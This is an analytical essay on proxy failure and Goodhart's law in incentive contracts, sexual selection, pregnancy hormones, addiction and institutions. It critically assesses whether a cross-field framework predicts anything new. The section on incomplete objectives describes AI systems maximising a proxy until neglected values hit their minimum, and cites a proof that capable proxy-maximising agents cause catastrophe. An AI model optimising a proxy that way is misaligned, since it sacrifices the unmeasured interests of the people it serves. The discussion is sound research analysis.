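To see how the parts interact, suppose that the survival threshold is fixed at a proxy output of 10 and that agents have a talent of 10, so their cost of effort is e²/10.

| Practice angle | Effort needed | Effort cost | Contribution to the goal | Cost minus intrinsic reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (proxy only) | 10 | 10 | 7.1 | 2.9 |
| 22.5° | 10.8 | 11.7 | 10 | 1.7 |
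| 45° (goal only) | 14.1 | 20 | 14.1 | 5.9 |

An agent devoted to the goal contributes twice as much to it as one devoted to the proxy, but needs twice as much effort to survive. If agents have no other motive, the proxy-only practice is the easiest to sustain and should spread. The last column adds an intrinsic incentive of one unit for each unit the agent contributes to the goal, which makes an intermediate practice the easiest to sustain.

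The simulation supports this. Without an intrinsic incentive, the average practice starts at 22.5° and moves towards the proxy, more quickly when competition is stronger. After 100 rounds, the goal has benefited most at a competition level of about 0.6. Above that level, more agents see no hope of winning and reduce their effort, and at 0.9 the average agent is worse off than if the contest gave them nothing. Some talented agents lose even though they contribute more to the goal than many winners.

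With the intrinsic incentive and 10,000 rounds, practices stop drifting towards the proxy before they all serve only the proxy. Competition affects how quickly they reach that point, but they stop at about the same angle at every level of competition. Agents whose practices mutate further towards the proxy need less effort to compete, but they contribute so little to the goal that they lack the motivation to keep up. The best level of competition in this long run is only about 0.2. Braganza calls the outcome *lock-in* because the system stays where it is even though everyone values the goal and knows how little they do for it.

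Braganza tested many variations of the model. When agents could choose their practices as well as inherit them, the final angle was about twice as far from the proxy, so the freedom to choose made the system less corrupt. In another version, he replaced the prospect-theory responses with a linear one and made reproduction proportional to proxy output. Moderate competition was then no longer best, but practices still drifted towards the proxy and eventually stopped. Moderate competition is therefore best only if people respond to losing in a particular way, while the drift needs only selection and inheritance.

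Intrinsic motivation plays a different role in a newer economic study, *The Value of Non-Value Maximizing Managers* (2026), which considers companies that pursue both profit and social impact, where profit is easier to measure. Investors may do best to appoint a manager who cares more about impact than they do, because they can then reward profit strongly without drawing too much effort away from impact. This requires an owner who picks the manager and sets the pay, whereas in Braganza's simulation the agents already have their motives and nobody chooses the level of competition.

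### Proxies that leave something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask what happens when a person gives a powerful machine an incomplete objective. In their example, the designers of a website that recommends content care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. Wellbeing is extremely hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement.

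The model describes the world as a list of such attributes. The person wants more of each, but resources are limited, so nobody can raise all of them forever. The machine changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as it can go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles down, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If diversity were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise revenue, so the proxy would not yet be at its maximum.

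This need not be a disaster, because the gains in revenue might be worth it. A further theorem identifies when the person's utility falls below any given level, provided that a neglected attribute can fall far enough. The condition is *compactness*, which means roughly that, for any level of utility, changing the world far enough in any direction gives a result that is either impossible or below that level.

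Neth (forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*) examines the condition with a two-attribute example. Let x be happiness, y beauty and x + y the true value, and suppose a state is possible only if 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. If the machine maximises happiness alone and beauty cannot fall below 0, it ends with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, for a total of 4.25. A world that started with 3 of each would lose 1.75 in total. If beauty could fall to −10, happiness would rise only to 4.32 and the total would drop to −5.68.

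Compactness holds in this example, yet a world that started with only 2 of each would have gained slightly with the floor at 0. Neth concludes that the condition is too weak to explain why proxies actually fail. It is also too strong, because it excludes every case where there is a limit to how bad things can get. Compressing the true value into a scale from 0 to 1 can leave the ranking of states unchanged. The machine will then still sacrifice beauty, but compactness no longer holds.

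Neth's replacement, *Actual Balance*, requires that some neglected attribute is now above its minimum, and that every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. The condition is met if the world starts with 3 of each attribute, but not if it starts with 2 of each. When it is met, maximising the proxy eventually leaves the world worse than it was. Neth points out that the result applies only to the long run, and that the model includes neither uncertainty nor strategic interaction.

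Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also propose two remedies. The machine could hold the neglected attributes constant, or the person could regularly replace the proxy with the attributes that matter most at the time. They prove that combining the two leads to the best possible state. Neth objects that the person would then have to measure every attribute and how much it matters, even though the proxy was used because measurement was difficult. A more modest strategy is to stop when things start getting worse, which only requires somebody to notice the decline.

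Changing the proxy is a remedy in this model because the machine pursues whichever proxy it has and never finds a way to raise that proxy without doing what it measures. On a proxy treadmill, the agent can find such ways, so each change leads to another round of evasion.

Later work on AI has extended this line of argument. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) treats the theorem as one of the attempts to formalise Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2009 claim that human value is fragile, meaning that optimising a slightly altered description of it would produce a world of little value. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy reward causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. It also proves that, however little information is available, some proxy would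 improve on the present if the agent's capabilities were limited enough, a result it calls Goldilocks' Law.

### Errors with heavy tails

The statistical models assume a fixed population in which each member has a measure M, equal to the goal G plus a discrepancy. They include no machine and no one who responds to an incentive. "Optimising" the measure means looking only at members whose M is above a threshold, and raising that threshold further and further. El-Mhamdi and Hoang assumed that the discrepancy was unrelated to the goal. They distinguished a weak Goodhart's law, where pursuing the measure further is useless, from a strong one, where it does harm.

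*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, by Adrien Majka and El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi, drops the assumption that the two are unrelated and sorts the outcomes more finely. In the best case, the measure stays informative and the goal approaches its maximum. In the benign case, the goal still approaches its maximum, but the measure stops being informative. In the weak case, the goal stays short of its maximum, and in the strong case, it falls to its minimum.

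If the goal and the discrepancy both follow bell curves, the expected goal above a high threshold is roughly the threshold multiplied by Cov(G, M)/Var(M), the covariance of goal and measure divided by the variance of the measure. Suppose the goal has a variance of 4 and the discrepancy a variance of 1. If they are unrelated, the expected goal is 80% of the threshold. If their covariance is 1, so that members with a high value of the goal also tend to have inflated measures, it is 71%. If their covariance is −1, it is 100%, because a member whose measure tends to understate the goal needs a high value of the goal to pass. In each case the correlation between goal and measure above the threshold shrinks towards zero, halving each time the threshold doubles, but the outcome is benign because the expected goal still rises with the threshold.

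The results differ if the discrepancy has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example in which the goal has an average of 1 and large discrepancies go with small values of the goal. At very high thresholds, each doubling of the threshold divides the average goal of the members above it by about 4 for one setting of the tail and by about 16 for a lighter tail. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's case, by contrast, the discrepancy is independent of the goal and thicker tails do more harm. So the effect of a heavy tail depends on how the discrepancy is related to the goal.

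Whether that connection holds is a causal question. Applied to the Hanoi rat bounty, the example assumes that the people who hand in the most tails are those who farm rats and catch the fewest wild ones. The signalling inequalities described earlier rule this out where signalling is honest, because the best senders then also send the strongest signals. Majka and El-Mhamdi leave out malicious players and call for empirical work on how common heavy-tailed distributions are.

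### The same formula with two meanings

Baker's best bonus and the fraction Cov(G, M)/Var(M) are the same expression. In the earlier hiring example, where a test score is equal parts ability and luck, the employer should expect a candidate's ability to be half the score. If we treat ability and luck as two independent ingredients, the score is g = (1, 1) and the goal is f = (1, 0), as in the bounty example, with ability in place of catching and luck in place of farming. Both calculations give (f·g)/(g·g) = 0.5. The angle between f and g is 45°, the standard setting of Braganza's simulation, and its cosine, 0.71, is also the correlation between ability and score.

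Both problems give one half because both involve finding how much of one vector lies along another. But the employer uses it to discount a score that the employer cannot change, while the officials pay it out, and their payment causes the farming.

A past correlation can therefore mislead the officials. Nobody farmed rats before the bounty, so records from that time would have shown a perfect correlation and a coefficient of 1, but the table shows that a bonus of 1 leaves no surplus. Gibbons credits Baker with the general point that a good performance measure encourages valuable actions, whether or not it correlates closely with the goal. For example, a company's earnings and share price may move together because the business cycle affects both, yet a manager paid on earnings may neglect anything that pays off only in later years.

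So an account of proxy failure as a fact about imperfectly correlated quantities fits the statistical models but not the bounty. The models also differ in most of the respects that matter to the theory:

| | What sets the strength of feedback | How the gap behaves | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker | The regulator chooses the bonus | Tails and rats removed stay in proportion | A low bonus |
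| Braganza | A fixed level of competition that nobody chooses | Practices drift towards the proxy, then stop | The agents' own commitment to the goal |
| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell | The machine always pushes as far as it can | Neglected attributes fall to their minimum | A floor, frozen attributes or a new proxy |
| *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* | A rising threshold | Depends on the tails and on how discrepancy and goal are connected | Light tails |

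Several models favour a moderate amount of pressure, with a bonus of 0.5 in Baker's model, a competition level of 0.6 or 0.2 in Braganza's, and limited capability in Goldilocks' Law. This agreement is weak evidence of a shared cause, because anything that helps in small amounts and harms in large ones has a best amount in between. The first two models are also not independent, since Braganza took the angle and the form of the effort cost from the economic models. He notes that his results agree with the economists' finding that a worse measure deserves a weaker incentive, but says that the underlying mechanisms differ substantially. Too much pressure also does harm for different reasons in each model: Baker's agent wastes effort, Braganza's agents give up, and the machine in Goldilocks' Law spends resources that the person wanted for something else.

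These models also do not support the defence based on physics, in which a simple model explains very different systems because their details make no difference. In these models, the details decide the outcome. For a world that starts with 2 of each attribute, raising the minimum value of beauty from −10 to 0 turns a loss into a gain, and a heavier tail can turn a benign outcome into a harmful one.

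### Where nobody designs the incentive

The agent's rule in Baker's derivation, a = bg, carries over to peafowl. Selection lengthens the peacock's tail for as long as an extra centimetre brings more in matings than it loses in survival, though no peacock calculates this. The other part of the derivation, in which a regulator picks the bonus that makes the surplus largest, has no counterpart. The "bonus" on a long tail is the number of extra matings it brings, which depends on what all the local females prefer. No single peahen sets it, and the male's reduced survival affects her only through the sons who inherit his tail. The formula for the best bonus therefore describes only an ideal for peahens, but it may also describe real contracts, since economists often assume, as Braganza observes, that competition between firms eliminates badly designed pay schemes.

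Braganza's simulation fits peacocks better than scientists in some ways, because chicks do inherit their fathers' traits and females do reject many males. But peacocks aren't committed to the quality of their species or discouraged by having short tails, so the parts of the simulation that depend on such motives don't carry over, including the point at which the drift stops. The drift itself carries over, but in birds something else has to stop it, most obviously predators.

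Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's assumption of limited resources is also realistic, since a male has only so much energy to divide between his tail and, say, his immune system. But selection doesn't reduce the immune system to its minimum, as their conclusion would imply, because a male without one would die before he could mate. Mating success depends on survival as well as looks, so selection always acts on the immune system, whereas their machine's objective leaves out diversity.

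Dopamine fits Baker's model if we treat the strength of the brain's response to reward as a bonus that evolution fixed long ago. Suppose each unit of effort spent on eating adds one unit to wellbeing and one to the dopamine signal. The best bonus is then 1, and the surplus is 0.5. Now add a drug that, per unit of effort, takes one unit from wellbeing and adds three to the signal. The person's effort on each activity equals the bonus times that activity's effect on the signal (a = bg), so they put one unit into eating and three into drug use. Wellbeing falls to −2, the effort costs 5, and the surplus is −7. The best bonus would now be zero, but the bonus stays at 1 because nobody can reset it.

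Applied to addiction, Baker's model captures why a response that served people well can ruin them when a new substance arrives. It leaves out how addiction develops. Repeated use dulls the brain's response, so the bonus changes with behaviour, whereas in Baker's model the regulator fixes it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model describes the later stage somewhat better, with the hours of the day as the limited resource and work, friends and health as the neglected attributes. Taken literally, it implies that every neglected part of life ends at its minimum, but hunger and sleep interrupt even heavy users.

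The Hanoi, peafowl and dopamine cases share a rule of response and a misaligned reward: agents do more of what earns the reward, and some of that does little for the goal. This is more than an imperfect correlation, which alone would not make agents change their behavior. By Woodward's standard it is still less than a common mechanism, because strengthening the feedback does not have the same effect in every case. Stronger feedback removes more rats if farming is harmless, changes nothing if each farmed rat cancels a caught one, and first helps and then harms if the agent draws on resources that the goal also needs. To tell which of these applies to a bird or a synapse, a researcher has to find out how much each way of raising the proxy does for the goal and how readily agents switch between them, since labelling the parts "regulator", "agent" and "proxy" does not determine either.

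## Whether the framework predicts anything new

Researchers in each field have to measure how each way of raising a proxy affects the goal. The framework could still be valuable if it led biologists or economists to look for something their own theories had not suggested. John and colleagues make such a claim when they write that the pressures towards and against proxy failure have "predictable consequences across systems and scales", naming instability, inflation and elaboration. Their most detailed example is a hormone of early pregnancy.

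### The embryo's hormone

After ovulation, the ruptured follicle becomes a small gland called the corpus luteum, which makes progesterone. The womb needs progesterone to keep its lining, and an embryo cannot survive without that lining. The corpus luteum needs steeply increasing amounts of *luteinising hormone* (LH) from the mother's pituitary gland. After about two weeks there is no longer enough LH, and menstruation begins unless an embryo supplies a substitute. Embryos of monkeys, apes and humans do this by releasing *chorionic gonadotropin* (CG), which resembles LH closely enough to keep the corpus luteum working. By the seventh week the placenta makes enough progesterone that the corpus luteum is no longer needed.

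In *Embryo Selection and Mate Choice* (2020), McCoy and Haig suggested that CG began as a kind of forgery. A mother could once end a pregnancy by withdrawing LH, but an embryo that made CG as a substitute could continue regardless. Mothers then evolved to need far more of the hormone, and CG became a real test, because only a healthy embryo can make large amounts of a complicated protein. At least 22% of human embryos, and perhaps more than 70%, die in the first month after conception. John and colleagues instead treat LH as the mother's original proxy for a viable embryo. In the 2020 version, LH is the mother's own hormone, and the proxy appears only once embryos make CG.

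The evidence for escalation is good. Part of the CG molecule comes from a gene that arose as a copy of an LH gene. Humans have six copies of this gene in each set of chromosomes, and rhesus macaques have three. CG also stays in the blood much longer than LH. The half-life of LH is about 25 minutes, whereas the shortest estimate for human CG is 11 hours. If both were produced at the same constant rate, CG would reach at least 26 times the concentration of LH, because concentration is proportional to half-life. CG lasts longer because of an extra section at the end of the molecule, which is an example of elaboration. Horses evolved CG separately, and theirs also lasts longer than their LH.

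Instability is harder to show, because no one observed the successive rounds of this contest. McCoy and Haig infer them from living species. The steep rise in the LH requirement does not occur in groups of mammals whose embryos make no CG, which supports the inference.

The same facts fit a different explanation. In *Selfish evolution of placental hormones*, Keegan and Patten (2022) propose that the genes for such hormones may spread by causing the miscarriage of embryos that do not inherit them. This requires the mother's own hormone to weaken during pregnancy, the placenta's version to make up the difference, and the two effects to be inherited together. Suppose a woman with one copy of such a gene would otherwise have four children, two of them carriers. If the embryos without the gene miscarry early and she conceives again, she might have three children, all carriers, which is one fewer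 child for her but one more copy of the gene. In this explanation the mother is not testing anything, so there is no proxy to fail.

### What the comparison with schools added

In 1993, Haig described pregnancy as a conflict between mother and embryo, and McCoy and Haig credit his 1996 paper with the expectation that hormone production would escalate while mothers became less responsive. The comparison with standardised tests came 24 years after the 1996 paper and gave biologists a vivid way to describe an arms race they already had a theory for.

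McCoy and Haig call Princeton's attempt to stop grade inflation, which lasted from 2004 to 2014, "a useful analogy". Critics had warned that low grades could harm students applying for jobs, and some applicants chose other universities. But Fisher had explained decades earlier why females keep a preference that the others share. The analogy also fits pregnancy poorly, because each embryo faces only one mother, and other mothers' standards don't affect its chances. A mother who required less CG would therefore not lose out as Princeton did, so we need another explanation for why her requirement persists.

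McCoy and Haig predict that the receptors that bind placental hormones will evolve rapidly in mothers, but the theory of conflict between parents and offspring predicts this too. They also predict that honest signals will acquire enhancers, such as feather structures that deepen a colour made by pigment. McCoy, Shultz and colleagues reported deceptive elements of this kind in birds in *The Corruption of Honest Signals*, at a meeting in January 2019, over a year before the prediction appeared in print.

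Another prediction comes closer to transferring an idea between fields. Campbell had argued that evaluators of social programmes should use several indicators when the stakes are high. McCoy and Haig infer that where very few males mate, females will come to rely on several independent signals. Biologists already had other explanations for multiple displays, so finding them would be weak evidence for the framework. A link between the number of signals and the share of males that fail to mate would be stronger evidence, and ornithologists could look for it by comparing related species.

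The comparison also led McCoy and Haig to ask in 2020 whether newborn marsupials show adaptations to the race for a teat, and three years later the target article answered by pointing to their strong forearms. But newborns need strong forearms to crawl to the teats even when there are enough for all. A better test would compare species. Northern quolls may have 17 newborns for eight teats, and Hartman's opossum had 18 for 13. If the race explains the forearms, newborns should put more of their growth into them in species where the competition is fiercer.

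### When a treadmill should run

Keith Harris, an ecologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, came closest to stating when a proxy treadmill, the cycle of hacking and counter-hacking, should occur. In Harris's commentary, the outcome depends on how fast receivers change their preference for a signal, how fast senders invest more in it, and how fast the resources needed to make each unit of it decline. John and colleagues had combined the last two rates under "proxy optimisation".

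Whether the burden of a longer tail eventually stops its growth depends on how fast the burden per centimetre falls compared with how fast tails lengthen. Suppose tails lengthen by 1% a generation. If the burden per centimetre falls by 2% a generation, the total burden falls slightly each generation and will never stop the growth. If the burden per centimetre falls by only 0.5%, the total burden rises by about 0.5% a generation, doubles in about 140 generations, and will eventually stop the growth. The table gives Harris's main cases.

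| Relative rates | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Preferences change fast, investment slowly, cost hardly at all | Costly signals can stay reliable |
| Cost falls faster than investment rises | Even costly signals inflate, and the treadmill runs unless investment rises very slowly |
| Preferences change slowly compared with investment | Inflated signals persist, and the treadmill slows down |

The last row implies that a fast treadmill does not mean the proxies are worse. A university that never revised its grading, for example, would have no treadmill, but its grades could still be worthless.

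Harris also used the scheme to separate two explanations of signals that animals seem unable to fake. Either each unit of the signal stays costly, or something unrelated to cost fixes the signal's level. A biologist could test the second explanation by checking whether whatever limits the signal is unrelated to the cost of making it. This evidence would be independent in the way the test of exclusion requires, because the biologist could collect it without first knowing whether the signal is honest.

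The scheme should also apply to institutions. For exams, researchers could track the price of coaching, the hours pupils spend on it and how often examiners change the exam. So far the predictions concern only directions, and Harris's commentary does not estimate the rates for any species. Harris writes that biologists had recognised that costs might fall over time but had not modelled this. Braganza and colleagues called the proposal interesting and worth developing, because it might show when a signal reflects an underlying value and when it only reinforces itself.

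### Addiction and the blocking experiments

Neuroscientists had a much riskier prediction to test. In 2004 David Redish published a computational model of addiction based on the idea that animals learn from surprise. *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* explains that the standard Rescorla–Wagner model changes an association only when a reward differs from what the animal expected from all the cues present.

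Suppose juice is worth 1 and each trial closes half the gap between the reward and the expectation. After repeated pairings with juice, a light predicts a value close to 1. If the experimenter then presents a tone together with the light and gives the same juice, the juice is no surprise, so the animal learns almost nothing about the tone. Psychologists call this *blocking*. An animal trained only on the two cues together would learn about both, and each would end up with a value of about 0.5.

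Redish proposed that drugs raise dopamine directly, so surprise never falls below a minimum, however well the user predicts their effect. Blocking should therefore fail when the reward is a drug. If an animal has already learned to expect the drug after a light, a tone presented with the light should still gain value on every trial. The minimum should also change what happens when an experimenter trains two cues separately and then presents them together with a single reward. With an ordinary reward, the animal expects too much and both cues lose value. With a drug, both should gain value instead.

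Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007), in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*, tested the main prediction by using the blocking design with rats and cocaine. Blocking occurred. The rats' earlier experience of one cocaine cue interfered with learning about the next, which should not have happened if cocaine always signalled a larger reward than expected. Later results were more mixed. Jaffe and colleagues reported in 2014 that rats which responded strongly to nicotine showed no blocking. This gives Redish some support, but according to *Application of a Prediction Error Theory to Pavlovian Conditioning in an Insect*, some researchers have had difficulty reproducing blocking in rats at all, so its absence is weaker evidence than its presence.

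Other evidence is also mixed. According to *Disordered gambling*, recordings from animals that gave themselves cocaine showed dopamine responses to both the cue and the drug, as Redish's model predicts. With juice, the response moves to the cue as the animal learns. Results in humans have been less clear. The model also implies that only drugs can cause addiction, which is hard to reconcile with compulsive gambling.

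Early models of this type also wrongly implied that a punishment straight after drug use would have no effect even on a new user. Animals ignore such punishments only after long use. *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* describes a successor that accounts for both punishment and blocking. In this model, the brain evaluates a choice at several levels, from the abstract plan to the detailed habit. Early punishment quickly makes the abstract plan unattractive, so the animal stops before a strong habit forms. After long use, the habit persists even when the plan looks bad.

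John and colleagues do not say how learning about one cue should affect learning about another, so their account is compatible with any of these results. If blocking occurs with cocaine, they can argue that something in the brain limits the damage the drug does to the dopamine signal, and if blocking fails, that the drug has corrupted the signal more thoroughly. Their account does cover gambling and overeating, which Redish's model leaves out, but only because it does not specify what happens in a gambler's brain. It also fits the fact that users need larger doses over time, but doctors knew this long before.

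John and colleagues do draw a practical conclusion. They suggest that if addiction is a natural consequence of pursuing goals through a neural proxy, calling it a brain disease may encourage too much medical treatment and too little social and economic reform. This may be right, but the experiments on cues have little bearing on it, since a brain disease can have social causes. Redish's model was wrong about cocaine in at least one respect, but the experiment that showed this gave later modellers something definite to explain.

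### Whether competition keeps measures honest

The proxy cascade is the idea that selection at the top of a hierarchy limits failure further down. In economics, it implies that organisations under stronger competition should game their measures less, because gaming eventually loses them customers or money. Studies of firms and public services can test this.

Princeton's experience is evidence against this, since competition for students and jobs punished its attempt to make grades more informative. Haig describes a related pressure on teachers. Administrators judge them by student evaluations, which depend on the grades teachers give, so teachers and students "collude" and grades become less informative. More competition for good evaluations would presumably make this worse.

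Victor Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests in the state of New York and reported in 2013 that garages with more local competitors passed considerably more cars. Drivers want a certificate, and garages that failed them were more likely to lose their business, so competition rewarded lenient tests.

The effect of competition can change direction, as it did in English hospitals. In the 1990s, hospitals competed for contracts from purchasers who could easily see waiting times but had little information about the quality of care. Carol Propper and colleagues found that where competition was stronger, waiting times fell while deaths after heart attacks rose. After a 2006 reform, patients could choose their hospital and the government fixed prices. Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Propper found that mortality then fell more where hospitals faced more competition.

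Competition keeps a measure tied to its goal when customers want the goal and can judge whether they are getting it, a condition that fits all these cases. A person who buys nails wants nails that work, whereas a driver wants a pass and a student may want a high grade. The cascade should therefore hold for nails but not for certificates. John and colleagues' version needs this qualification, because a regulator can face intense selection from people who prefer the corrupted proxy.

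Milind Watve, an independent researcher in India, makes a similar point about science. Watve argues that a business can correct its lower-level measures because its owners monitor profit directly, while the organisations that fund and manage research have no objective view of whether knowledge is advancing and may therefore mistake the proxies for progress. Watve cites research on type 2 diabetes, arguing that despite a great deal of funding and many publications, it has not succeeded in preventing or curing the disease or reducing deaths from it.

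Watve also coined the term *proxy complementarity* for cases in which several parties gain from inflating the same measure. For example, journals want citations, and authors want to publish in highly cited journals. Reviewers may ask authors to cite their work, and authors may agree in return for acceptance. Watve thought such advanced forms of failure might be hard to find outside academia. Braganza and colleagues thought the idea would generalise, and the garages are evidence for this, since drivers and garages both gain from a lenient test. They resisted Watve's claim that the measure has devoured the goal, because so many scientists still complain about it.

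### Remedies borrowed from other fields

Commentators also proposed remedies meant to work across fields. Kurth-Nelson and colleagues argue that a diverse and changing set of proxies protects against failure in brains, societies and genomes. In the brain, separate circuits pursue food, drink and mating, and they regard addiction as the system getting stuck on one goal. Groups of people solve problems better if the members first work alone and then combine their solutions. If everyone in a population always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors, a mutant that always plays paper takes over, then scissors beats paper, and the population can cycle without improving, whereas a varied population has to find strategies that are actually better.

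These examples involve different kinds of variety. The people in the experiment had different solutions, but the experimenters could have judged every solution by one measure. Rock-paper-scissors players use different strategies but share a single score. Only the brain's separate drives are clearly multiple proxies. Evidence about exams or synapses is even less able to settle the paper's suggestion that proxy failure might explain why we see no other intelligent life in the universe.

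Baker's incentive model, applied earlier to the Hanoi bounty, shows how using several proxies can help. Suppose the officials also pay for a receipt signed by each householder whose rats a catcher removes. A catcher now gets a tail and a receipt for catching a rat, but only a tail for farming one and only a receipt for asking a friend to sign falsely. If the officials pay the same bonus for each tail and receipt, the best bonus falls from 0.5 to 0.33 and the surplus rises from 0.25 to 0.33. The table extends the calculation to more measures, assuming that each can be gamed in its own separate way and costs nothing to collect.

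| Number of measures | Best bonus for each | Surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Payment for catching alone | 1 | 0.50 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first few measures, and all of it depends on the measures having different weaknesses. If rat farmers could produce receipts as easily as tails, a second measure would add nothing. The model therefore supports choosing measures carefully more than it supports using many of them.

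Heather Browning and Walter Veit recommend this for animal welfare. Scientists in the field wanted colleagues to take them seriously, so they at first measured stress through heart rate and hormones in blood or faeces, which seemed objective. These measures gave little information about whether an animal enjoyed anything. Browning and Veit think that a few measures of different aspects of welfare could stop the treadmill, because together they would have a direct causal link to the animal's actual state.

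This contradicts the usual reading of the treadmill, in which each new proxy gives agents something new to hack. Researchers could compare the two expectations by following farms after new welfare measures are introduced. If farmers soon learned to improve the scores without improving the animals' lives, the treadmill would have continued. Braganza and colleagues supported more accurate measures but did not discuss whether adding them would end the cycle. They proposed changing proxies slowly enough that agents can respond to each one, but not so slowly that they can hack it. They also suggested giving separate teams different proxies, perhaps partly isolating the teams so that agents do not merge the proxies into one. They cited a 2023 study in which artificial learners with several parallel goals adapted better to changing environments, but those learners were not trying to outwit anyone.

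Higgins and colleagues propose a general trade-off in which a measure that is easier to read tends to be less faithful to its goal. Their example is the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, a 36-item measure of social ability that psychologists usually score as one total. Several studies have found that the items do not behave like measures of a single ability. In a review of many samples, half the estimates of the test's internal consistency were below the conventional minimum. Researchers still compare populations by their total scores because totals are easy to report.

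The trade-off is a useful warning, but it does not always hold. The measure of output used for the windscreen installers described earlier was both easy to read and close to what their employer wanted. Haig recommends vague criteria because they are harder to game, but he adds that they make it easier for the people in charge to choose corruptly. A university that hid its admissions criteria would make coaching less effective and favouritism harder to detect. Deciding how much to reveal requires estimating both risks, and the framework does not include those estimates.

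### Whether "unless constrained" can be refuted

John and colleagues' central claim is that a proxy diverges from its goal when nothing counterbalances or constrains the pressure on it. They also allow for many other outcomes, from harmless inflation to the collapse of the whole scheme, and suggest that persistent failures may reflect weak opposing pressures.

An observer can therefore explain any history after the event. The proposition becomes refutable only if the observer measures the constraints first. The observer can find out Harris's rates, what a signal costs different senders and what a firm's customers want before looking at the gap between proxy and goal. If a careful search found high stakes, easy ways to cheat and no opposing pressure, and the proxy still tracked its goal for years, that would be evidence against the proposition.

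The hypothesis about complexity is a candidate for such a test, but it needs to be stated more precisely. Suppose there are N ways to raise a proxy, and a method's effect on the proxy is unrelated to its effect on the goal. The chance that the same method is best for both is 1/N, so it falls from a half with two methods to a twentieth with twenty. This agrees with the hypothesis. But however many methods there are, the one that is best for the proxy is, on average, exactly as good for the goal as one picked at random, so rewarding the proxy neither helps nor harms. The damage depends on whether the methods that raise the proxy most tend to be bad for the goal, and we can't learn that by counting them.

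An experiment could vary complexity and the ease of cheating separately. Participants could earn money for their score in a computer task, with some groups given more methods to choose from and others given easier ways to cheat. If the gap between score and goal depended only on how easy it was to cheat, complexity would be the wrong variable. Later work that adopts the framework's vocabulary has not necessarily tested it in this way. Neth's paper, for example, proves results about a model and does not examine whether proxies in real systems diverge from their goals when the framework predicts they will.

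Schools would be a good place for a field test because pupils' learning can be checked independently of the official test. McCoy and Haig cite evidence from Texas, where scores rose sharply after the state attached high stakes to its tests but pupils' reading did not improve. Researchers who knew of a similar reform in advance could record how teachers might raise scores, how each method affects reading and who would notice if reading suffered. They could publish an estimate of the gap between gains in scores and gains in reading before the first results, then check it against a separate reading test with no rewards attached.
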